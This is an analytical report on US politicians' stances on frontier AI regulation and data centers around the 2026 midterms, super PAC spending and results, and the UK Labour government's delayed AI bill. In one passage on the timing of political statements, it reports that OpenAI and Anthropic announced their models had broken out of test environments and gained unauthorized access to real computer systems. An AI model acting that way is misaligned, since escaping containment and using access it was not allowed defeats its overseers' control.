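J.B. Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, promoted a bill that requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks, with an outside party reporting each year on whether they do. The bill specifies the procedure but lets the companies choose the standard. A bill in the Massachusetts Senate goes further by requiring independent evaluations of the models every four months. Anthropic backed the Massachusetts bill, and OpenAI backed a narrower version. A voter who heard only that a governor wanted "independent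 oversight" couldn't tell whether the governor meant checking that companies follow their own frameworks or evaluating their models.

Kelly's plan would tax leading AI companies to pay for job training and longer or larger unemployment benefits. It is a clear position on AI, but it wouldn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Senator Ruben Gallego, also of Arizona, likewise had a specific jobs program. Although he called frontier AI "a true existential threat", his main proposal for dealing with it was procedural. He wanted the Senate to set up a select committee.

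Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, asked on 17 September for federal rules that would require third-party oversight and more transparency and "prioritize safety above all else". By December he was saying that responsible policy could require slowing the development of advanced systems until someone could show they were safe. This resembles a conditional commitment, but like the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act, it doesn't require anyone to act, and he hasn't said what would count as safe or who would judge.

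Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia sounded more specific at a campaign rally, where he said that a capable president would "rush inspectors into frontier labs" and lead the world toward a treaty. But he presented these actions as duties that Trump was neglecting, which told voters very little about what he himself would vote for.

Governors, like the governing parties that Downs described, had a practical reason to be more exact than most senators, because the orders they issued and the bills they signed needed specific terms. The precision of Newsom and Pritzker may therefore reflect their jobs as much as their courage or strategy.

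### Republicans: definite voices, no common position

Among Republicans, the main problem was that prominent figures made definite but inconsistent statements. In mid-September, Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and described himself as "the only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs". That same month, he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the leading AI companies. The accord relied on measures such as internal and external safety audits and left room for later regulation, according to the Associated Press. In November he said that guardrails were acceptable, then told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

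These statements differ less on policy than they seem to. A president who accepts voluntary audits and opposes binding law would be at about 1 on the 0-to-10 scale, and almost everything Trump has signed fits there. But the statements contradict each other on whether the danger is real, because if it is a hoax, there is no reason for even voluntary audits. Voters therefore can't predict how Trump would respond to a serious accident.

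Vice President JD Vance has been more consistent. In Paris in February 2025 he warned European leaders against burdensome AI rules, and in September 2026 he said that AI companies' requests for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse". He worries that big companies would use strict rules to shut out smaller ones, as Stokel-Walker explains. Voters know what Vance opposes, but they know less about what he would do if warnings about AI risk turned out to be right.

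Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called on 14 September for slowing AI development so that the government could catch up and put "stricter protocols and guardrails" in place. This contradicted Trump, who called the warnings a hoax the same day. Rogers didn't say who would slow the companies down or for how long. He was more specific about data centers, on which he wanted a one-year moratorium in Michigan. His Democratic opponent, El-Sayed, wanted to halt frontier research, create a regulatory agency and turn AI companies into public benefit corporations.

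El-Sayed also used Trump's remarks against Rogers, arguing that Rogers would put the president's wishes first. Rogers hadn't publicly responded by 18 September, according to ABC News. A candidate who disagrees with his party's president has an obvious reason to avoid drawing attention to it, but the lack of a response is weak evidence that this was Rogers's motive.

In Texas, the Republican Senate nominee Ken Paxton campaigned on his lawsuits against social media companies and on restricting how AI chatbots interact with children. He said nothing about the safety risks that researchers at the major AI companies had described, and his campaign didn't answer ABC's specific questions about federal AI regulation. He evidently didn't object to regulating technology companies in general, so his silence was selective. He may have wanted to avoid contradicting Trump or may have had no view, and the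 record doesn't show which. The AI platform of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, was mostly about jobs and chip exports, with a more general call for federal guardrails.

DeSantis instead made his disagreement public. He has been among the loudest Republicans in favor of state regulation of AI, Mills and Curi reported, while others in the party distanced themselves from Trump to varying degrees. He can't run for governor again, and many people expect him to run for president, so standing out may help him. In Congress, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas said he was drafting legislation with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar, on AI's "catastrophic risks," which Trump had dismissed.

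The clearest statement of why a party stayed silent came from a Republican operative, who told NPR anonymously that the party wasn't commenting publicly on data centers because views within it varied. The remark, published by KERA News, directly supports the internal-split explanation. It also shows that the party knew about the split and chose silence in response.

The operative also knew the popular answer, that data centers were acceptable if they paid for their own energy. So the party had a tested position and still preferred not to adopt it officially. A Senate Republican campaign memo from the same summer called data centers a "sleeper issue" and warned the technology industry that if Senator Jon Husted of Ohio lost, politicians across the country would become wary of such projects. Party officials were clearly considering how their positions could hurt them in elections.

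Both pieces of evidence concern data centers, though, and no comparable admission about frontier AI has become public. The same behavior would be reasonable to expect on frontier AI, because Trump and Rogers disagree about slowing AI at least as much as the party disagrees about data centers. But that is an inference from one anonymous person's account of another issue.

### What the speed of the change implies

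For at least some politicians, a shortage of ideas wasn't the obstacle to taking a clear position. Several proposals appeared within ten days in September, while a politician who had been unable to decide what to propose would probably have needed some months. Some of the proposals already existed. California's legislature had passed Newsom's two bills before Coxon spoke, six House members from both parties had proposed outside audits in July, and Thune had told Reuters that month that he had been working on his legislation "for quite a while".

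Politicians might still have been uncertain about how serious the danger was. But better technical evidence had come before Coxon's posts, which mainly added an insider's judgment. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. OpenAI had paused some training by the time Axios published its August survey, and the presidential hopefuls still avoided the question.

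Some politicians may have been honestly uncertain. Those without a technical background have to rely on other people's assessments, and it is reasonable for them to pay more attention when executives who profit from AI say that it needs rules. On that view, OpenAI's and Amodei's change of position was important evidence even though it contained few new facts. Vance drew the opposite conclusion from the same statements.

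Those statements also made it less politically risky to speak. Leading the Future still had its money in mid-September, so its donors remained a threat. But Greg Brockman, one of the network's main funders, is president of OpenAI, which was now asking for mandatory safety rules. A Democrat who supported audits could quote the companies in reply to an attack. This would help explain why Newsom and Pritzker chose measures close to what the companies accepted, but not why Khanna went much further.

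Frontier AI became a more salient issue at the same time, at least among politicians and journalists. Bores said in September that its salience had "climbed dramatically", and David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, told a party conference in November that "we're watching the birth of a new political issue". Voters in the midterms still put economic concerns first, but a presidential hopeful needs the attention of activists and reporters two years before the general election, and those groups had noticed the issue. After 22 officials responded to Coxon within a day, anyone who stayed silent was also more conspicuous.

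The timing therefore counts against the idea that most of these politicians were still working out what they thought. It is consistent with some having held back because speaking seemed risky, and others not having bothered because few people were asking. It can't distinguish between these explanations, since speaking became less risky and attention rose in the same week. The consultants' advice in April shows that some Democrats held back because of the risk, but not how many.

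A split within a party should take longer to resolve than a candidate's silence, and the Democrats' split has lasted. A month after the election, lawmakers still hadn't agreed on whether to create the new Senate committee on AI or on preemption. Democratic groups were also still working on their wording. Tomorrow Together, which had spent $6.5 million supporting candidates who wanted more regulation, announced a $1.1 million research project on how to talk to voters about AI (Riccardi, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*). The project shows that the party's allies choose their language deliberately, but that language could be either clear or vague.

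In August, Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, had speculated that the presidential hopefuls were waiting for the midterm results before taking clearer positions, which would give their silence the option value that Meirowitz described. If so, most of them did not wait that long. Harris, Newsom and Buttigieg all spoke in September, more than six weeks before election day.

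## Did clear positions on AI help or hurt candidates in the 2026 elections?

Four weeks after the elections of 3 November 2026, Trahan (2026), the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had rewarded clear positions on AI. Trahan cited exit polls and dozens of local votes on data centers, and concluded that it was "obvious that candidates who promised rules on AI won." Many of them did win, but so did many Democrats who said little about AI, because the party had one of its best elections since Watergate.

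Roberts's *US mid-terms* (2026) reports that Democrats led the national vote by about 13 points. They won 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and held 55 Senate seats to 44, with some races still uncalled, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). Donald Trump won the popular vote by about 1.5 points in 2024, so the country moved 14 or 15 points toward the Democrats in two years. A Democrat running where Trump had won by 10 could therefore expect to win by 4 or 5 without taking any position on AI. This estimate is rough because House and presidential votes aren't the same, but a candidate's AI position can only explain the difference between the estimate and the actual result.

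### Contests within one party

A national swing between parties can't explain the result of a primary. The most expensive House primary of the year was held on 23 June in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

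Lasher wasn't vague about AI either. He also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), and had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Voters chose between two supporters of the same law, so the result doesn't show whether a candidate who avoided the subject would have done better.

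The race offers more evidence about the effect of money, though not much. The AI groups spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him. Shortly before the vote, WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* reported that the heavy advertising seemed mainly to have raised Bores's profile in a crowded field. Afterwards, Axios carried the claim that the attacks had lifted him to within a few thousand votes of winning, but nobody can know how he would have done without them. Lasher, who won without a large AI backer, told the two companies in his victory speech that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026).

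Consultants who had told Democrats in April not to provoke the industry could point to Bores's defeat. But attacking Bores also hurt Leading the Future. Greg Brockman backed out of giving the group a second $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to its part in the race, according to Bloomberg (via NDTV Profit). Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself in mid-October. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the group received no new donations in the third quarter. Candidates who spoke up in the fall therefore had less to fear from the group than Bores had in the spring, even though it still had tens of millions of dollars.

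Results in other primaries were mixed. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed won the Democratic nomination for the Senate. The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie's* described his plan during the primary, and he said he wasn't afraid of retaliation from AI companies. One of his rivals, Mallory McMorrow, also made AI central to her campaign, so this race, like the one in Manhattan, wasn't simply a contest between a clear position on AI and a vague one.

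In Wisconsin, Francesca Hong set herself apart from the other Democrats running for governor by backing a moratorium on data centers. She lost the nomination to David Crowley, who won in November. Her position seemed popular in polls, but it was not enough to win her the primary. Voters may dislike the idea of a data center nearby without wanting a statewide ban, or they may have preferred Crowley for other reasons.

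In the fourth case, in Los Angeles, Representative Jimmy Gomez lost in November to Angela Gonzalez-Torres, a fellow Democrat. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants stricter AI rules, spent against Gomez and put $300,000 into supporting Gonzalez-Torres, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The group had been running ads about politicians' AI positions, so the result is some evidence that such attacks can work in a safe Democratic seat. But voters were also discontented with incumbents that year, and it isn't clear how much of the campaign was about AI.

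### Michigan, Texas and frontier AI

El-Sayed's race against Mike Rogers is the best general-election test of a clear position on frontier AI. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that El-Sayed called AI the most important issue of the election and proposed a ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. Rogers had also called for slowing AI down, but didn't say how. El-Sayed won, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*.

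El-Sayed would probably have won without an AI plan. Rogers lost the 2024 race for Michigan's other Senate seat by less than half a point, when Trump carried the state, so a swing much smaller than the national swing in 2026 would have beaten him. El-Sayed also easily outraised and outspent Rogers, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. He tied AI to jobs and affordability, so voters who cared about their wages could support him without having a view on superintelligence.

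El-Sayed's win puts a limit on how much the plan could have hurt him. In a closely divided state, any votes he lost by wanting to ban superintelligence were fewer than those he gained from the swing and his other advantages. This matters because in August almost no potential Democratic presidential candidate would say anything about Bernie Sanders's call to stop building uncontrollable machines. But the limit is loose, because with the swing in his favor, El-Sayed could have lost several points over the plan and still won.

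In Texas, James Talarico was much vaguer about frontier AI and won too. His Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, had said nothing about its risks. Trump had carried Texas by almost 14 points, so by the benchmark the race should have been about even, and many things could have decided it. Talarico, like El-Sayed, outraised his opponent, although Elon Musk spent $205 million supporting Paxton. Paxton was also unusually vulnerable. The Texas House had impeached him in 2023, although the state Senate acquitted him.

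A Democrat with a precise plan for AI won in Michigan, and one with a general call for guardrails won in Texas, so a candidate could win a major race in 2026 with either approach. The two results don't show that clarity makes no difference, because the states, opponents and budgets were all different.

Two candidates who had written state AI laws also won seats in Congress. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's transparency law for frontier AI companies, won in San Francisco. His district is so Democratic that the general election couldn't show whether the law hurt him with Republicans or independents. Public First had also transferred $3 million to a committee supporting him.

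Manny Rutinel won Colorado's 8th district, which the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, had won by less than a point in 2024. Rutinel made his work on AI central to his campaign, but the Colorado law he sponsored deals mainly with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, so it isn't a position on frontier AI risk. A 2-point swing would also have been enough to defeat Evans.

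### Ohio, South Carolina and Mississippi

Data centers featured in more of the prominent races. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted the "face of data centers" and blamed him in another ad for giving $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations. Brown won, even though the crypto industry spent $64 million trying to defeat him. He had lost the state's other Senate seat by less than 4 points in 2024, when the crypto industry also spent against him but data centers were not one of his themes. The national swing was about four times the size of that deficit, which is enough to explain his gain without the data center message.

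South Carolina is harder to explain by the national swing alone. Annie Andrews, a Democrat, ran ads calling Senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%. Trump had carried the state by 18 points, so it swung about 22 points toward the Democrats, 7 or 8 more than the country did. The slogan might account for some of that difference.

The Mississippi result casts doubt on that. Trump won the state by 20 points in 2024, but Democrat Scott Colom defeated Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith in a race that took networks days to call, so Mississippi also moved by more than 20 points. Colom campaigned on living costs and health care, according to CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset*, and had no slogan about data centers.

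AP's *Mississippi elects Democrat Scott Colom as state's first Black US senator* (2026) gives several other reasons for the upset, including the state's large Black population, discontent with the economy and Hyde-Smith's missteps. After she seemed to brush off high beef prices by telling consumers to choose other proteins, a Colom ad showed voters saying they would choose another senator. When Trump brought Hyde-Smith on stage at a rally in late October, she spoke for six seconds. Graham's ties to Trump may also have hurt her. He had handpicked her for the race, and Andrews portrayed her as his puppet, according to Newsweek. A message about data centers could have supported that charge, so its separate effect is almost impossible to measure.

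Graham's loss isn't evidence that accepting the AI industry's help hurts candidates. Two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting her, but Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that one of them began spending only in the final weeks, as her seat looked increasingly vulnerable. She was already in trouble when that money arrived, though it may still have hurt her by giving Andrews something to attack.

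### Did late changes of position work?

Several candidates changed their positions on data centers during the campaign. Texas Governor Greg Abbott had welcomed investment in them, but in 2026 he endorsed an "audit" of their growth, then froze new grid connections, which Blair Levin described as a reversal. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, promised an immediate moratorium and unseated him, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

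Abbott's reversal could have helped him and still not been enough. Suppose a voter wants a policy of 8 on a scale from 0 (welcoming every data center) to 10 (banning them), and the voter's loss is the square of the distance between 8 and the policy a candidate would adopt. If Abbott had stayed at 2, the loss would have been 36. After the freeze, the voter thinks Abbott is equally likely to govern at 2 or at 6, so the expected loss falls to 20. Hinojosa, at 9, still gives the voter a loss of only 1. A politician who changes position late is also hurt by the doubt this creates. If the voter were certain that Abbott would govern at 6, the loss would be only 4.

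The Texas results can't show whether this happened. According to Miller and colleagues, Democrats won nearly all the statewide races, so Republicans who hadn't reversed their positions lost too.

Husted made a smaller move, sponsoring a bill to stop data centers from raising household bills. It failed to pass, and he lost. Vivek Ramaswamy also lost his race for governor of Ohio. His conditional moratorium resembled that of his Democratic opponent, Amy Acton. If voters believed both candidates, data centers gave them little reason to prefer either, and other issues must have decided the race. If they didn't believe Ramaswamy, his case looks more like Abbott's.

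Byron Donalds, who promised to protect Floridians from higher electricity bills, is the main Republican counterexample. He won the governorship in a race that should have been nearly even according to the benchmark. But Senator Ashley Moody, another Republican, also held her seat in Florida, so the state seems to have moved less than others for reasons unrelated to Donalds's ads.

Democrats adjusted too. Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, had generally supported data centers until his Republican opponent criticized him as too friendly to tech firms. He then signed an executive order putting new conditions on data center approvals, according to Brookings. People could have voted for Shapiro because he changed course, because they liked his earlier position, or because they opposed Trump. Comparing his result with Abbott's would mostly show the effect of running as a Democrat rather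 than a Republican in 2026.

### What the super PACs' records measure

AI groups claimed success based on how many of their candidates won. Public First supported 17 congressional candidates, and 10 won (59%). Leading the Future supported 48, and 41 had won when Bloomberg counted, with two races uncalled. Hyde-Smith has since lost one of those races, in Mississippi, so the final total is 41 or 42 (85% or 88%).

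Leading the Future's win rate is higher mainly because it chose safer candidates. Early in the primaries, Irwin wrote in *What the first AI elections tell us* that Public First was choosing candidates it liked and helping them win, while Leading the Future was "claiming sure-fire winners as its own." In the fall, most of the roughly $10 million that Leading the Future spent on the general election also went to safe seats. If, hypothetically, 40 of its 48 candidates were in seats they couldn't lose, its 85% win rate would mean that it won only one or two of the other eight. Any realistic number of safe seats makes its record in competitive ones much worse than 85%.

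Sataua's results for the most competitive races are more informative than either total.

| Race | Leading the Future side | Public First side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Graham (R), $4.8 million | None | Andrews (D), 51.1–46.7 |
| Nebraska Senate | None | Ricketts (R), $274,485 | Ricketts (R), 50.3–43.7 |
| Florida 25th | Moskowitz (D), $259,574 | Singer (R), $857,426 | Moskowitz (D), 51.5–46.4 |
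| Montana 1st | Flint (R), $590,428 | None | Forstag (D), 51.5–45.7 |
| North Carolina 1st | Buckhout (R) | None | Davis (D), 50.1–46.8 |

Party predicts the results in the table far better than the backers' views on AI do. Every Democrat won, and the only Republican winner, Pete Ricketts, was running against an independent. In Florida's 25th district, the network that wants stricter AI rules supported the Republican, who lost to the Democrat supported by the network that wants lighter rules.

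Electing a candidate also doesn't always advance the policy their backers want. Leading the Future's network spent more than $2 million supporting Donalds, who then endorsed state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Another of its top beneficiaries, the Utah Democrat Ben McAdams, wants "federal guardrails to make sure this technology happens carefully and transparently". Many of the winning candidates it backed had little record on AI, and few of the groups' ads mentioned the subject, so voters are unlikely to have chosen them for their AI positions.

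Estimates of the groups' spending depend on what each one includes. Sataua cites the tracker Tech Influence Watch, which counts $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Bloomberg reported more than $63 million for Public First, by its own numbers, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future, or at least $117 million together. Bloomberg's figures are probably larger because they include state races, like Donalds's, and activity that doesn't appear as spending on a federal candidate. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives the highest total, more than $180 million, but it covers what AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups. The groups hadn't spent all of that money by election day, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million left.

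Even the highest of these figures is far below Musk's $445 million. He spent $205 million in Texas, more than double what the AI super PACs spent on all 68 House and Senate seats, but his candidate lost.

Win rates are poor evidence of whether positions on AI helped or hurt candidates, but they still matter to politicians. Molly White, who runs Tech Influence Watch, told NPR before the Bores primary that whichever side won would use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates." Such a threat can work without a sound causal argument if candidates believe it.

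### Were AI boosters more likely to lose?

Newsweek came closest to a systematic test. It reported on 4 November that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost were AI "boosters" on its scorecard, and concluded that the lawmakers most enthusiastic about AI were the most likely to lose. But establishing that would also require knowing how many boosters kept their seats.

If being a booster made no difference and the 15 losers were a random draw from Republicans in competitive seats, the chance that at least 13 of them were boosters would depend on how common boosters were among all Republicans in those seats.

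| Boosters among Republicans in competitive seats | Chance of 13 or more among 15 losers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 3% |
| 70% | 13% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 90% | 82% |

The result would be striking if half of these Republicans were boosters, but unremarkable if four in five were. Newsweek didn't publish the share, but it rated the average congressional Republican a "Lean Booster" on data centers, so the share was plausibly high.

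The other problem is that the numbers are small. If 40 of 50 Republicans in competitive seats were boosters, and 13 boosters and 2 of the others lost, the loss rates would be 33% and 20%. One more defeat among the ten others would raise their rate to 30% and nearly close the gap. Newsweek counted the morning after the election, and more defeats followed, with Democrats ending up with about 40 more House seats than they had won in 2024.

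The Senate figure is even weaker. Newsweek wrote that two of the five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent," had booster scores. Two of five is 40%. The figure is 60% only if it includes Graham, whom Newsweek mentioned for her AI donations, not her score.

A better comparison would match AI boosters with skeptics in districts that voted alike in 2024, then check which group lost more ground. Newsweek has the scores to do this, but even a clear gap might not be due to the candidates' positions on AI. Boosters may also have been closer to Trump, whom 63% of the electorate disapproved of according to Kelley in *Weekly Grounding #163*, and voters could have punished them for that.

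### Did AI decide votes?

Journalists disagreed about how much AI mattered. Miller and colleagues, covering election night for Politico, wrote that Democrats had made Big Tech a foil "and they couldn't stop winning". Chow (2026) wrote in Time's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers had helped shape key races. Hashim (2026) argued in Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI didn't seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

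These views are less opposed than they sound, since an issue can shape a campaign without changing its result. Miller and colleagues themselves mention strong national headwinds against Republicans. Many of the people they quote, including Bores and the heads of Public First and Guardrails Alliance, spent the year arguing for stricter AI rules, so they had reason to see the results as vindication. Hashim also favors strong AI legislation, and his doubt is somewhat more persuasive because it goes against his own interest.

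The available numbers support Hashim. In an October New York Times/Siena poll cited by the Cato Institute, fewer than 1% of voters called AI and data centers the most important issue in their vote for Congress. If 1% of the electorate had switched from Republican to Democrat because of AI, the margin would have moved by 2 points. The Democrats' smallest lead among the races they won in the table of super PAC spending was 3.3 points, in North Carolina's 1st district.

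AI could still have mattered as a second or third reason for many more people. Over half of voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centers were a major factor, and Cato notes that these voters leaned Democratic. But they may have leaned that way already and adopted their party's complaints. The share of voters who called the issue a major factor was 55% in Ohio, where Brown had made data centers a main theme, and 53% in Mississippi, where Colom ran on other things. If campaigning on the issue had made it much more important to voters, the two states should have differed by more than 2 points.

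The ballot measures are the strongest evidence that AI affected how people voted. According to Fortune, voters restricted data centers in 40 of 41 local measures, by an average of 49 points (roughly 74% to 26%). Measures carry no party label, and a party's 13-point national lead can't produce a 49-point margin. Still, 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and communities that put a data center on the ballot were probably more hostile to them than most. The proposals also ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. The results show that a precise, strict position on local construction can be very popular, but they aren't evidence about support for testing, licensing or pausing frontier AI.

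Politicians may not wait for better evidence. In October, Levin predicted that if Brown won and Abbott lost, the story would become that "Sherrod was right on data centers and AI, and Abbott was wrong." Brown won, Abbott lost, and that became the story. In April, Alex Jacquez had said that many candidates would find it easier "to say nothing" than to risk the industry's money. After the election, he told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now fear angering voters over AI far more than they feared that money.

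## How have parties in Britain, New Zealand and other parliamentary systems handled AI commitments?

In *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), Chueri and Törnberg compared how politicians in 33 countries talk about AI and work. They collected 1,514,950 speeches that members and ministers gave in national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The sample includes Britain and New Zealand, as well as some presidential systems such as the United States. The study covers only jobs, skills and working conditions, so it offers no direct evidence about frontier AI risk, but it allows a comparison between governing and opposition parties.

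The researchers searched the speeches for AI terms in many languages and found 19,411 that used them. They then had an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read these without telling it the speaker's party. It identified 5,317 that linked AI to work, and recorded whether each speaker presented AI as a threat, an opportunity or both, and what response the speaker wanted. The model was right about relevance for 98% of 538 speeches that a person had also coded, and for 86% of 190 speeches chosen because they were difficult.

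Ideology mattered most in whether speakers presented AI as a threat or an opportunity. Radical-left speakers presented it as a threat in about nine out of ten speeches that took a clear view, while conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right speakers presented it as an opportunity in 80% to 86%. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often. Some of their speeches were about risks to workers and others about investment and modernization, so a voter who heard both would struggle to tell which would guide policy.

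Being in government made a smaller difference. After controlling for party family, country and year, Chueri and Törnberg found that speakers from governing parties were more likely to present AI as an opportunity and support its adoption, while opposition speakers were more likely to present it as a threat and support regulation. They suggest this is because governments feel pressure to deliver growth and modernize public services. But they describe the finding as an association, which could also arise if parties that already favored AI were more often in power.

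The study records the direction of a speech but not its precision, so a minister who promised "safeguards" and one who introduced a licensing bill could both count as favoring regulation. Much of what counted as regulation was also far from frontier AI. Copyright and creative work made up 36%, while human oversight and the management of workers by algorithm made up 13%, or about 3% of all the responses that speakers proposed. Even in early 2026, only about 0.6% of parliamentary speeches were about AI and work, so much of the silence could reflect low salience rather than strategy.

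### Labour's promise of binding rules

Britain's Labour Party moved from opposition into government in July 2024, in the middle of the study's period. Its election manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", which a Labour writer quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). This was clearer than most of what American candidates offered two years later. It said which companies Labour would regulate and ruled out a voluntary scheme, but it didn't say what the rules would require. They could mean incident reports, at 4 on the 0-to-10 line, or licensing, at 7.

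In that month's King's Speech, which opens a session of Parliament and sets out planned laws, the new government said it would now "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, a critical column from spring 2026, a draft bill was due by the end of 2024, and ministers later promised a consultation. Neither had appeared some 20 months after the speech.

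*AI leadership requires legislation* (Centre Think Tank, 2025) links part of the bill's delay to Donald Trump's return to office, which made ministers wary of rules that might soon diverge from American policy. Labour sources were suggesting by then that the bill might wait until the King's Speech of May 2026. Transformer's *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI* still described the bill as forthcoming when Kanishka Narayan became AI minister, a little over a year after the election.

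Narayan's statements were more cautious. In a written answer to Parliament on 3 December 2025, he said that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence, but that the government had to take the possibility seriously. A week later, in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025), he said the government would ensure that AI companies "are able to make their own products safe". He pointed out that the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, had already examined more than 30.

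The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill. Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) found only related measures, such as powers to let businesses test AI products under controlled conditions. In a Commons answer a week later, Narayan listed "robust regulation at the point of use" among the government's policies. This approach shifted the duty from the companies that build models to the organizations that use them. A rule at the point of use could stop a hospital from relying on a faulty diagnostic tool, but it would do little about a model that escaped its developer's control.

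### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. The government wouldn't support it but was exploring narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Later that month Burnham told the United Nations that Britain would work toward "a single set of global principles and standards". British officials were meanwhile threatening developers with legislation if they weren't open about new models, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

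At Labour's conference, Narayan gave a new reason for not legislating. He claimed that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, so he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this overstated the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the law doesn't forbid the training itself. Copyright law also does little to restrict models trained abroad. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain, it had to drop its claim about training because there was no evidence that the training had taken place there.

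On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that he wanted the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027, when Britain will hold the presidency. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails":

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
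- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks;
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. When MPs asked about an AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government has set no timetable for a bill.

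| When | Labour's position | What would show it broken? |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 manifesto | "Binding regulation" on companies developing the most powerful models | No such law by the next election |
| July 2024 | "Seek to establish the appropriate legislation" | Very little, since seeking is enough |
| December 2025 | Ensure that companies are able to make their own products safe | Nothing definite |
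| May 2026 | "Robust regulation at the point of use" | Nothing definite |
| September 2026 | "A single set of global principles and standards" | Nothing definite |
| November 2026 | Manchester Compact first, national legislation later | No G20 agreement by November 2027 |

Labour's latest position is easier to check than the four before it because it has a date. But it replaces a promise that Labour could have kept with its own Commons majority, and it depends on other governments. Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". Any compact he signs will probably be loose, and if he refuses to sign one, Labour can blame Washington.

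The plan also leaves little time for a domestic law. If ministers wait for the summit, they will have less than two years to pass one before the next general election, due by August 2029. They have already gone longer than that without introducing a bill. Burnham acknowledged that AI might advance too fast for governments to wait until November 2027.

### Why hasn't Britain legislated?

The government mainly argues that AI needs common rules and that Britain is well placed to broker them because of its ties to the United States, Europe and China. The leading companies are mostly American and Chinese, so a British law might have limited reach. Ministers also say that existing regulators can handle much of the problem. They repeated this on 20 November in reply to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had asked for comprehensive AI legislation with stronger independent oversight.

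Critics have answered most of these points. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies based elsewhere, so one jurisdiction's law can reach foreign developers who want to sell there. Centre Think Tank argues that delay also causes problems, because businesses can't tell which rules they will face and the European law may become the standard by default. The Computer Weekly column quotes Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who warns that "wait and see" inevitably becomes "whack-a-mole". The column also rejects the idea that a country has to choose between innovation and regulation.

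Some Labour politicians have offered other explanations. The LabourList writer blamed "competing priorities", which suggests that other bills mattered more than AI. Darren Jones, a cabinet minister under Starmer, thought the government wanted to stay in "lock step" with the United States, partly because the AI Security Institute has special access to American models. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reports that Jones still wanted Burnham to sign a Finnish-led declaration calling for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. More than 20 countries had backed it, including Germany, Canada and Ireland.

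Jones gives the most strategic of these explanations, that ministers are avoiding a commitment in order to protect something they value. Burnham gave it some support before his first meeting with Trump. He said he was looking for a "sweet spot" between being a "doom monger" and embracing AI without more guardrails, and that he would assure Trump of this approach. There is less evidence of strategy than in the United States, where consultants described the electoral calculation to reporters.

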